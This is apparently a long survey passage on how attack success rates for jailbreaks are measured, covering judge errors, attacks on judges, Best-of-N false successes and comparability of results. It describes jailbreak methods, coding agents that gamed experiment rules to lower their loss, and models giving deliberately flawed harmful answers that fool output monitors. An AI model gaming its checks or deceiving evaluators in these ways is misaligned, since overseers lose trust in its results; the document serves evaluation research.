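A red-teaming program can do something similar if it records which template worked on which kind of request and uses that record to choose templates. The successes are real if the judge scored them correctly, but some of them may reflect coincidences in the particular behaviours tested. Only what the record captures about the target model itself will help with other behaviours.

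Testers can limit the damage by revealing less about the test set. But *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) reports that any efficient safeguard that works for arbitrary questions needs a test set whose size grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions. This limit describes the worst case, and researchers who aren't trying to exploit the test set may be far from that case.

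### Why the two sides do not cancel out

It would be convenient if attackers and defenders pushed the score in opposite directions and left it about right. They exploit different mistakes, however. Let r be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

reported ASR = r × s + (1 − r) × f

An attacker gains by raising f, which means producing harmless responses that the judge takes for harmful ones. A defender gains by lowering s, so that harmful responses pass as harmless. Even if neither does anything of the kind, the errors rarely balance. The judge in *AgenticRed* had an s of 0.93 and an f of 0.25. With those values, a true rate of 90% would come out as 86%, and a true rate of 10% as 32%. False positives matter most when a defence is strong, because almost every response is then a failure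 that the judge could get wrong. (The two values come from one set of responses and could differ on others.)

Suppose the judge's errors do balance, and 40 out of 100 responses are harmful. The judge misses 15 of these and wrongly counts 15 harmless ones as harmful, so it reports an ASR of 40%, which is correct. But 30 of its 100 verdicts are wrong, and 15 of the 40 responses it lists as harmful are harmless. A developer who uses this list to train the next model will teach it to avoid some harmless answers, and will leave some harmful ones out of the training.

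In published work, the errors often do not cancel out. A paper about a new attack usually compares attacks against existing defences and reports the highest-scoring one in its abstract. A paper about a new defence does the reverse. Each figure is biased towards its own side, and a reader cannot remove the bias by averaging the two, because the papers tested different things.

The rivalry between attackers and defenders can help expose judging errors. Defenders have good reason to look for false positives in results that make them look bad, and attackers have good reason to look for false negatives. If both sides publish the model's responses, each can check the other's work. A program that receives only the score provides no such check on the judge.

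### An observed case: agents that improve attacks

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues observed this kind of selection in *Claudini* (2026). They gave coding agents 33 published attacks, with their results, and told the agents to produce a better one. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new attack program, ran it and checked its score. The score was a loss like GCG's, where lower is better. They fixed the amount of computation per attack and the length of the suffix (the added tokens).

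In one experiment, the target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that sorts messages into safe and unsafe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its attacks on a single harmful request. The team then tested them on 40 held-out requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Attack | Loss in training | Loss on held-out requests | ASR on held-out requests |
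|---|---|---|---|
| TAO (published) | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30% |
| I-GCG (published) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5% |
| MAC (published) | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40% |
| Best from the agent's second run | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80% |
| Best from the agent's first run | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75% |

Of these five, TAO had the best training loss but did worst on new requests. The agent's attacks did less well in training but much better on new requests. The first version of the paper, from March 2026, gave lower figures, 40% for the best new attack and at most 10% for the published ones, but the lead was large in both versions.

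Some of the 80% may be luck, because the team reported the attack with the highest held-out ASR from each run. With 40 requests, the standard error of a rate near 80% is about six points. Luck would add only about 16 points even to the best of 100 equally good attacks with independent errors, and the lead over I-GCG is more than 32 points.

Later in the first run, the agent ran out of real improvements. From about version 95 onwards, it lengthened the suffix beyond the limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and began each attack from the best suffix of the previous one. Reusing suffixes let it accumulate more computation across attacks than the rules were meant to allow. The training loss fell from about 1.2 to 0.6 with the lucky starting points, and to 0.03 with the reused suffixes. About half of the run's 189 versions came after the agent had begun to game the rules. These tricks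 did not work on the held-out requests, so the test exposed them as intended.

In another experiment, the team studied attack programs without harmful content by having agents force models to output random ten-token sequences, using 15-token inputs. Within eight attempts, an agent based on GPT-5.5 noticed that the input was long enough to hold the target sequence, so it could put the sequence there from the start. This shortcut had a loss of 0.09 on the sequences used for development and 0.04 on held-out ones, where it beat every legitimate method. The best attack from Claude Opus 4.6 had losses of 0.12 and 0.26.

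The team then tested the methods as real prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign, a model that Meta had trained to resist them. The Opus attack succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter version. The shortcut did worse than the best published attack with automatically tuned settings, which succeeded 82% of the time. Among the methods GPT-5.5 had developed without the shortcut, the one with the lowest training loss had a poor loss of 2.10 on held-out random sequences, yet GPT-5.5's best method without the shortcut succeeded 92% of the time on the injection task.

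Testing on held-out data revealed the first kind of gaming but not the second. A lucky starting point helps only with one particular request, so it doesn't help with new ones. The GPT-5.5 shortcut exploited a feature of the task that every random sequence shared, so ten thousand more sequences would have made it look even more reliable. The researchers found the shortcut by reading what the agent had done. They told the agent to stop and left the method out of their main comparison. A test on a different task then confirmed that the shortcut was of little use.

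Gains also shrink on new kinds of material, even when nobody has cheated. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes an attacker model whose developers kept the version with the best ASR on a validation set. Training raised its ASR from 34% to 85% on the kinds of goal it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on other kinds. A reader who saw only the first result would expect far too much improvement on other kinds of goal.

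### What happened with ImageNet and Kaggle

Reused tests have caused less trouble in machine learning than this reasoning might suggest. Researchers spent about a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

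When Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new pictures, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they chose only the easiest candidates for the new ImageNet test, the original accuracies almost came back. Overfitting to the old pictures should have made recent models fall furthest, because they had been through the most tuning, but they fell least. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

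*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) avoided the problem of harder pictures by using 120 competitions from the website Kaggle. Kaggle scores entries on a public part of the test set during a competition and on a private part at the end. In most competitions, the two parts are split at random from the same data. The public and private scores agreed closely, and even among the top entries the differences in accuracy were typically below one percentage point. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or a split that was not random.

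One explanation is the similarity that Mania and colleagues measured. Another is that successful ideas in machine learning are simple. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested this with AI research agents on eight datasets. One agent developed a model, using a validation set to check its progress. A second agent then had to reproduce the result from a description of at most 32 tokens, without seeing the validation set, and it largely succeeded. A description that short can carry very little information about the validation set, so the method cannot depend much on that set's peculiarities. The first agent did just as well when it was told only whether each attempt beat its previous best.

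Much work on attacks and defences probably resembles this. The agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by combining published ideas and adjusting settings, and the resulting attacks worked on models and tasks the agents had never seen. The evidence is less reassuring for small tests. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, so luck adds less than half a point to the best of 20 results. Attack papers often use only 50 or 100 requests, which makes many red-teaming tests closer in size to the Kaggle exceptions than to ImageNet.

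A larger difference is that a classifier cannot change the label on an ImageNet picture, which someone assigned before the classifier saw it. In red teaming, the judge reads a response that both the attack and the defence have shaped, so either can change the verdict without changing the harm. Recht and colleagues collected new pictures but kept the same labelling rules. That is the right way to test for overfitting to particular pictures, but it would not reveal a flaw in the rules. The held-out random sequences in *Claudini* had the same limitation.

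Bertran and colleagues' agents did overfit when given access to the validation data and told to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better on the validation data than on held-out data. The advantage disappeared when another agent tried to reproduce the result from only a short description, so this check could distinguish real progress from overfitting. It works because a dataset's peculiarities take many words to describe, but a flaw in a judge may take very few. "Answer in the style that the judge mistakes for harm" would fit easily into 32 tokens, as would the GPT-5.5 shortcut, and either would keep working on new data measured with the same flawed score.

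## When attacks and defences exploit the judge

Judge hacking means raising or lowering a success rate by causing the judge to err, intentionally or not. How often it happens depends partly on what the judge checks for, and early judges checked for very little.

### From refusal phrases to trained judges

In 2023, Zou and colleagues counted a GCG attack as successful if the model's response contained no phrases typical of a refusal. This check takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it shows only that the model did not refuse in the expected words.

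Many other attacks used a prompted judge, a general-purpose model given the response and written instructions for judging it. PAIR and TAP used GPT-4 as the judge. The judges for two other attacks received the attacker's input and the response but no plain description of the behaviour, so they had to infer from a disguised request what the response was supposed to contain.

Other researchers fine-tuned a model specifically for judging. Perez and colleagues were already using a classifier for offensive text in 2022, so this approach did not start as a response to the failures of prompted judges. A fine-tuned judge that anyone can download stays the same, whereas a company can change or withdraw the model behind a prompted one.

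HarmBench's main judge is of this kind. Mazeika and colleagues first adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts agreed well with human labels. Then they generated at least 10,000 varied responses, had GPT-4 judge them, and trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B Chat, on the cases where its verdicts differed from GPT-4's. They repeated this 15 times.

They also proposed that any judge should first pass three tests with unusual responses. In the first, the response opens with a refusal and then carries out the behaviour anyway, so the judge should count it as a success. The second uses random harmless paragraphs and the third uses harmful answers to a different request, and the judge should count neither as a success. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on each test, and each judge's agreement with people on about 600 ordinary responses:

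| Judge | Agreement with people | Refusal, then compliance | Random harmless text | Harmful answer to another request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 69.9% | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| GPTFuzzer (fine-tuned) | 75.4% | 68.9% | 96.3% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard (fine-tuned) | 66.9% | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with PAIR's instructions | 88.4% | 89.0% | 100% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench (fine-tuned) | 93.2% | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

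The search for refusal phrases did worst on random harmless text, because it counts any response without a refusal as a successful attack, and a paragraph about gardening rarely contains one. GPTFuzzer's judge handled those paragraphs well but usually counted a harmful answer to the wrong question as a success. The 93.2% for HarmBench's own judge is probably slightly too high, since the team had adjusted GPT-4's instructions on the same human-labelled responses. The three tests also cover only the kinds of odd response that somebody thought of in advance, and an attack may produce others.

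### Jailbreaks that produce nothing useful

One paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4, and printed the opening of what looked like bomb-making instructions. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The full responses they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent, with nothing anyone could act on.

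Their own judge, StrongREJECT, therefore grades how useful a response would be to the attacker:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two grades run from 0 to 1. An answer that complies but is useless scores close to zero, as a refusal does. HarmBench's judge, by contrast, gives full credit for a clear attempt.

To compare judges, Souly and colleagues paid five people to grade 1,361 responses from four models under 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the search for refusal phrases scored responses 0.48 too high on average, and PAIR's prompted judge scored them 0.15 too high. HarmBench's judge and the main version of StrongREJECT were both within about 0.01 of the human grades on average. The refusal search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

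Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks made models worse at answering. When an ordinary model answers a harmful request poorly, the cause might be its safety training or the jailbreak's effect on its abilities. To separate the two, they tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training, and also applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce the quality of the answers, though PAIR still produced detailed harmful answers. A researcher who selects attacks by how rarely the model refuses will therefore tend to keep some that mainly make its answers worse.

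### Attacks with a judge in the loop

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) distinguishes explicit from implicit judge hacking. In explicit judge hacking, the attack uses the judge's verdicts as feedback. GCG-REINFORCE, for example, uses a judge's scores to search for suffixes that produce responses the judge rates as harmful. This is a more sensible aim than GCG's, which is only to make one opening of the response likely, but a harmless response that the judge wrongly rates as harmful helps the search as much as a harmful one does. PAIR can have the same problem when it uses a judge's feedback to revise its requests, although the paper lists it among the attacks that use no such feedback.

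HarmBench forbids the most direct way of exploiting the judge, which is to develop an attack or a defence using the same judge that produces the final score. Attacks that need a judge while they run can use a second one, which Mazeika and colleagues trained from a different base model on half of the first judge's training data.

They argued that the two judges were different enough to keep the final score valid. On the human-labelled responses, the second judge made 51 errors and the final judge made 41, and they shared 26 of these. If the errors had been independent, they would have shared only three or four. The final judge was wrong on about half of the responses that the second judge got wrong, compared with 7% of all responses. (The paper also gives the second judge's agreement with people as 88.6%, which would mean nearly 70 errors, but the overlap would still be far above chance.)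 If a search learns to fool the second judge, many of its false successes would therefore probably survive the final scoring.

People can also attack a judge on purpose. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, built a system called RobustJudge to test 15 attacks on judges and eight defences. They took deliberately poor answers to tasks such as translation and coding, then edited them to try to raise the judge's score. Some attacks inserted fixed phrases, such as fake reasoning, and others searched for text that would raise the score. The strongest overall combined several fixed-phrase attacks.

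No defence was best in every respect. Breaking the text into different tokens stopped the most attacks but made the judge much worse at its normal work. Using another model to look for manipulation was a better compromise, though it needed an extra model call for each answer. A commercial judge run by Alibaba resisted the standard attacks but gave inflated scores to optimised text with a long suffix.

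These results apply only indirectly to jailbreaks. In RobustJudge, the attacker writes the answer that the judge reads, while in a jailbreak test the target model writes it. A jailbreak attacker would first have to get the target model to produce text that misleads the judge. An automated search could find an input that does this by chance, even if its designer never thought of attacking the judge.

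### False successes from repeated attempts

In implicit judge hacking, the attack produces so many responses that the judge wrongly marks some of them as harmful. Best-of-N is the main example. It randomly changes characters in a request, collects a response to each version and keeps the one that a judge rates most likely to be harmful.

Suppose that a judge wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless responses as harmful, and that an attack which never works makes 1,000 attempts at a behaviour. If the judge's errors are independent, the formula for repeated attempts gives the chance of at least one false success:

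1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 = 63%

Testers who count a behaviour as broken after one positive verdict would give this useless attack an ASR of 63%. With 100 attempts the ASR would be about 10%, and with 10,000 almost exactly 100%.

To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the judge must mislabel no more than about one in 19,500 harmless responses. If a judge makes no errors on n harmless responses, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, so confirming the one-in-19,500 rate would take more than 58,000 labelled responses without a mistake. HarmBench's comparison with people used about 600 responses.

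In practice, a judge's errors are not independent. A judge that correctly classifies one refusal will normally do the same for a thousand copies of it, which makes false successes rarer than the formula suggests. But false successes could be much more common for a behaviour where the target model keeps giving borderline answers. Best-of-N's random changes also make the responses more varied, so they are more likely to include one the judge misclassifies.

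The proportion of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct is called its precision. In terms of the earlier symbols (r for the true success rate, s for the share of successes recognised and f for the share of failures wrongly counted):

precision = r × s / [r × s + (1 − r) × f]

A judge that catches every harmful response and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones has a precision of 99% if one attempt in ten succeeds, 50% if one in 1,000 does, and 9% if one in 10,000 does. The same judge can therefore be reliable for a strong attack and almost useless for a weak one that relies on many attempts.

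### An audit with more than 6,000 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how often this happens. It used 100 behaviours chosen at random from HarmBench's 400 text behaviours to attack four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 32B and two Gemma models, with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. The five attacks were GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR, Best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and direct requests repeated without any disguise.

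A version of StrongREJECT's judge scored every response. The team then had people rate many of the responses that scored above 0.5, on a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Responses rated 3 or higher counted as harmful. As in HarmBench, a response could count even if its instructions would not have worked.

The paper gives the number of labels as both 6,442 and 6,642. The second figure is correct, because the team labelled 2,370 responses and contractors another 4,272. The paper also swaps the percentages of harmful and harmless responses. People considered 1,437 responses harmful, or 22%, and 5,205 harmless, or 78%. The harmful share cannot be 78%, because harmful responses are the top three of the scale's five steps, and each step has fewer responses than the one below it, so the top three can hold at most 60%.

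Of the responses that StrongREJECT's judge had marked as harmful, people found nearly four out of five harmless. In Souly and colleagues' test, the same version of the judge had given harmless responses an average score of only 0.035. Both results can be true, because attacks that make thousands of attempts produce so many harmless responses that even rare errors add up. The 22% depends on how many responses the team labelled from each attack, so it is not a general measure of the judge's precision.

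The team then tested whether four other judges (HarmBench's judge, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge) could tell the harmful responses from the harmless ones. They balanced the sample so that half of the responses for each model and attack were harmful, which left 2,746 responses and meant that guessing would have been right 50% of the time. On direct requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. The paper gives the average over all four judges as 53% in one place and 57% in another.

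A different cutoff between harmful and harmless would not have helped much. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a judge gives a random harmful response a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B, the area ranged from 0.48 on GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 on GCG.

Agreement among the judges was not a good sign of correctness either. The team gave each response a concordance score, which is 1 if all the judges agree and 0 if they split evenly. For several behaviours, the average score was close to 1 even though the judges were consistently wrong. The judges made many of the same mistakes. One was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on responses that the other three all got wrong.

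The team also compared responses from early and late in each attack. People's grades hardly changed, although they should have risen if optimisation made responses more harmful. The filter may explain part of this, because it had already removed most of the refusals. The remaining responses suggest that the attacks mainly get past the refusal and do little to make the answer more harmful.

### How the filter affects the result

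The team labelled only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. These accuracies therefore don't show how the judges perform on all responses. For example, if 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, a judge that is right on 99% of those and only 55% of the rest is still right on 94.6% overall.

The filter also made the test harder because one language model had already misjudged every harmless response in the sample as harmful, and other models with similar training may well make the same mistake. The team chose responses this way because most attempts fail, and paying people to label thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. But the sample contains none of the harmful responses that StrongREJECT's judge missed, so the audit cannot show how often the judge missed them.

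It also tested only four purpose-built judges, all at least a year old when the paper appeared. The newest general-purpose models might do better with careful instructions. The target models had no added defences. The team expects defences to make judging even harder, especially those that make a model produce nonsense in response to harmful requests.

### Correcting a success rate

The audit's main correction is to multiply the reported ASR by the judge's precision. If the reported ASR is 80% and only a quarter of the judge's positive verdicts are right, the corrected rate is 20%. In one of the team's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of all the attacks and the lowest corrected one.

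This correction removes false successes but does not add back the harmful responses that the judge missed. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reported ASR gives a fuller correction:

r = (reported ASR − f)/(s − f)

For the judge in *AgenticRed* (s = 0.93, f = 0.25), a reported ASR of 60% means a true rate of 51%. The judge's precision would then be 80%, and multiplying the reported ASR by this precision gives 48%. This three-point gap is small, but it grows if a defence makes the judge miss more harmful responses. The fuller formula needs human labels for a sample of the responses that the judge marked as harmless, which the audit did not collect.

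A rate for whole behaviours raises a further question, because testers usually count a behaviour as broken after a single positive verdict. If the judge's precision is 25%, one positive response gives only 25% confidence that the attack really worked. With k independent positives, the confidence is:

1 − (1 − 0.25)^k

Five positives give 76% and ten give 94%, so the audit recommends collecting several positive responses for each behaviour before counting it as broken. The calculation again assumes the positives are independent, and ten copies of the same misleading answer provide no more evidence than one. Testers therefore need positives that differ in substance, or a person to read a few of them.

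### When the defence misleads the judge

A defence can also exploit a judge, and adding an apology may be enough. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models to choose the safer of two responses. In one test, the two were identical except that one began with an apology and a refusal, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic version by 97 percentage points (the share of comparisons that version won minus the share it lost).

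The effect was smaller in a more realistic test, where the two responses came from different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's responses raised the share of comparisons that model won by up to 15 percentage points, though with Command R as the judge the share fell by 8 points. Changing which response came first moved the result by as much as 29 points. The larger judges usually agreed with people more often than the smaller ones did but were not consistently harder to mislead, so a judge that often agrees with people may still have this weakness.

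These judges compared pairs of responses, so the figures do not translate directly into an ASR. Judges that grade single responses can be sensitive to style too. *Know Thy Judge* found that small changes, such as a different response style, could shift the error rates of common safety judges by up to 0.24. A developer could benefit from this unintentionally if safety training rewards apologetic openings, because the model may learn to apologise and then comply, which is the first case in HarmBench's entry tests.

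*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some advanced models also answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but contains deliberate errors that make it harmless. More capable models were better at this. These answers fooled every monitor tested that read only the model's output.

This kind of dishonesty makes a model look less safe than it is, and makes the attack look stronger. It also makes HarmBench's definition of success hard to apply, because that definition depends on willingness rather than skill, and a model that gives wrong instructions on purpose may produce the same text as one that makes an honest mistake. In the study, linear probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations, reliably distinguished the two. Outside testers can use probes only if they have white-box access.

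### Which remedies help

Human checks are the most direct remedy, and they need not cost much. Souly and colleagues paid $2,500 to have 1,361 responses labelled five times each, about $1.84 per response. At that price, a team could spend less than $200 to have five people check one positive response for each of 100 behaviours. Checking only positive responses can lower an ASR but never raise it, so testers should also check a random sample of the negatives. People without the right expertise, such as in chemistry, will still miss deliberate errors in an answer.

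A held-out judge costs less at scale. It prevents attackers from tuning directly to the final score, and it can help with repeated attempts if they have to submit a single response per behaviour. But the audit in effect tested this remedy, with poor results. One judge had chosen the responses, and four others could barely tell which of its choices were right. Because the responses were filtered this way, the audit is a good guide to how much a second judge adds, though a bad one to ordinary accuracy.

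Panels of judges have the same limitation. If three judges each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote errs only 2.8% of the time, but if they all make the same errors, the vote still errs 10% of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant got their best results from a panel of three models, including two chosen partly because they favoured opposite positions. The panel was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected it. In the audit, where the judges shared many errors, averaging their scores did not bring the result into line with the human labels.

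Another option is to test only behaviours that judges handle well. The audit's team selected 41 of their 100 behaviours this way and called the result ReliableBench, on which average accuracy was 70%. Some of the improvement is probably luck, because the team appears to have chosen the behaviours and measured accuracy on the same responses. The balanced sample had only about 27 responses per behaviour, so picking the best 41 of 100 equally difficult behaviours would raise apparent accuracy by roughly 4 to 9 points. Such a test also leaves out harms that are difficult to judge, which may interest attackers just as much.

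Testers can sometimes replace the judge's opinion with a factual check. For copyrighted text, HarmBench compares pieces of the response with pieces of the original, so an apology or a confident tone doesn't affect the result, though the comparison would miss a loose paraphrase. For prompt injection, testers can do a similar check using logs. Few other harmful requests allow such a check, because testers can't, for example, safely follow a model's instructions for a weapon to see whether they work.

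## When two attack success rates can be compared

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, two attack success rates may not be comparable, because they may measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues treat every ASR as an estimate of some probability, and argue that researchers should first state which probability they mean. A threat model does this by specifying three things:

- the success criteria, which define the responses that count as undesirable
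- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful requests attackers make and how often
- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the settings of the target model

In an actual test, the judge stands in for the success criteria and a list of behaviours stands in for the distribution of goals.

Two ASRs can support the claim that one system is safer, or one attack stronger, if the comparison has both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing for that purpose. Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own probability. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part, because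 they cover different lengths of time.

Using the same procedure does not guarantee a fair comparison. If a developer trains the new version of a model on a benchmark's requests, running that benchmark on the old and new versions no longer shows which is safer. A fair comparison sometimes needs different procedures, such as when testers measure toxic speech in English and French against one shared definition.

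Readers can check coherence if a paper describes its methods, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success rate ambiguously and that published code often leaves out the calculation. Validity is harder to establish, partly because nobody knows how often real attackers pursue each goal.

### One attempt or many

An attack that succeeds on 2% of tries, whatever the request, has an attack success rate (ASR) of 2% if testers allow one try per request. If they allow fifty tries and count a request as broken after any success, the same attack on the same model has an ASR of 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

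In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared GCG with their own method, Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation collected eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. GCG got a single response, using the suffix from the last of its 500 steps. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have tried 392 of the suffixes GCG produced along the way.

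They also tested whether the settings themselves mattered. They took the same 100 requests, from a list called MaliciousInstruct, and collected 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, the one-attempt ASR stayed at about 20% under almost all of them. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are. Most of the apparent advantage therefore came from combining randomness with many attempts. (On the 7B version, the one-attempt rate also rose noticeably with temperature.)

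The one-attempt rate can stay the same while the 49-attempt rate rises, because different patterns can produce the same 20% average. If 20 of the 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, 49 attempts still break only 20. If all 100 succeed a fifth of the time, 49 attempts will break practically all of them. Higher temperatures moved the model towards the second pattern, with fewer requests that had no chance of succeeding.

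For the same reason, 64% is the most that fifty tries could give an attack with an average success rate of 2%. If the attack always worked on 2% of requests and never on the others, the result would still be 2%. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allowed for such differences by giving each request its own chance of success. They assumed that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Once testers have measured the ASR after n attempts, the predicted ASR after a larger number N is roughly:

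ASR(N) = 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

The exponent α is small if many requests have a close to zero chance of being broken on each attempt. With an α of 0.4, an attack that breaks 60% of requests in 100 attempts would break 84% in 1,000. If every request were equally hard, the figure would be over 99.9%. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR after 1,000 with an average error of 1.7 points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

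Rankings can change with the number of attempts too. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Best-of-N's random changes did worse than another attack, ADV-LLM, on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed a ranking on Vicuna 7B, an older open-weight model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception, which sets the request inside a fictional story, scored 32% with one. When both were limited to five responses per request, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The rewriting attack also had one starting point instead of five in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

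A useful baseline is to send the plain request as many times as the attack tries its own inputs. Chouldechova and colleagues did this on Llama 2 7B Chat and got a success rate of 83% with fifty attempts. This was close to the 88% Chu and colleagues had reported for the best of 17 jailbreaks, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different judges.

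Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to the same model 100 times each, at a default temperature. With one attempt each, none of the requests succeeded. After 100 attempts, a judge that followed StrongREJECT's instructions counted half of the requests as successful, and an informal manual check gave 42%. None of the eight jailbreaks in the study scored above 30% on this model with that judge, although each had at most 25 responses per request.

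The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone with a script can try thousands of times unless the provider notices the similar requests, but someone who hides an injection in one email may get only one chance.

### Different requests, templates and access

Chu and colleagues also compared success rates between categories of harm. They reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often on "political activities", with an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. But Chouldechova and colleagues judged nine of the ten requests in that category borderline at worst, often because they asked whether the model could do something rather than asking it to do so.

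Better requests would not fully solve the problem, because nobody has matched the categories for difficulty. One category may be like a beginner's exam and another like a graduate exam. Comparing categories would make more sense if each contained a sample of the harmful requests that real users send.

Papers also differ in whether one template has to work for every request. Chu and colleagues use "Top-1 ASR" for the share of requests that at least one variant of an attack breaks, while the GPTFuzzer paper uses the same name for the score of the single best template. These two scores can differ widely. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench behaviours with each of the three sets of instructions its developers published. Against Mistral 7B, the best set broke 69% of the behaviours, and the three together broke 88%.

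The meaning of a rate also depends on how much access the attackers had to the system. A system with an ASR of 10% under transfer attacks may be no safer than one with an ASR of 40% under attacks developed directly on it, because the first system's attackers never had the chance to adapt to it. A similar problem arises if one attack is scored on the requests used to develop it and another on new requests.

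### Judges that err differently on different systems

Two systems' scores are not comparable, even with the same judge, if the judge makes different mistakes on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. Suppose the judge recognises 76% of system A's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, and that the figures for system B are 90% and 30%. A's measured attack success rate is then 46% and B's is 60%, although the systems are equally safe.

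Andriushchenko and colleagues noted that both of their judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. In the same paper, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ASR of 40%. A judge based on an OpenAI model reversed the order, giving Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%.

The choice of judge can affect attacks just as unevenly. Nguyen and colleagues included attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Of the eight attacks, these had the highest ASR (96%) under a search for refusal phrases and the lowest (2.7%) under the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions. The team reviewed 50 responses from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. However, no judge was always the strictest. A fine-tuned classifier gave DeepInception an ASR of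 zero on all three models, while the judge with StrongREJECT's instructions gave it an average of 37%.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on nearly 5.3 million responses, using ten attacks and 25 models. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower attack success rates, as its stricter definition would suggest. But the gap varied by attack and model, with biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% across models. Without human labels, the team could not tell which judge was more accurate.

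### Nine setups and some hidden settings

Mazeika and colleagues surveyed ten papers on automated red teaming and found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks. One paper had people judge responses for 40 behaviours, another had a language model judge responses for 390 behaviours, and the GCG paper searched responses for refusal phrases. GCG appeared in six of the ten papers, but under five different setups, so readers could not use it as a common baseline.

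One of the unstandardised settings was response length, which could change the ASR by up to 30%. The ASR fell as responses got longer, probably because a judge that searches for refusal phrases is more likely to find one in a longer response. Chouldechova and colleagues see this as a sign of a faulty judge, since extra text at the end rarely makes a harmful answer harmless. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens and uses a judge that is less sensitive to it.

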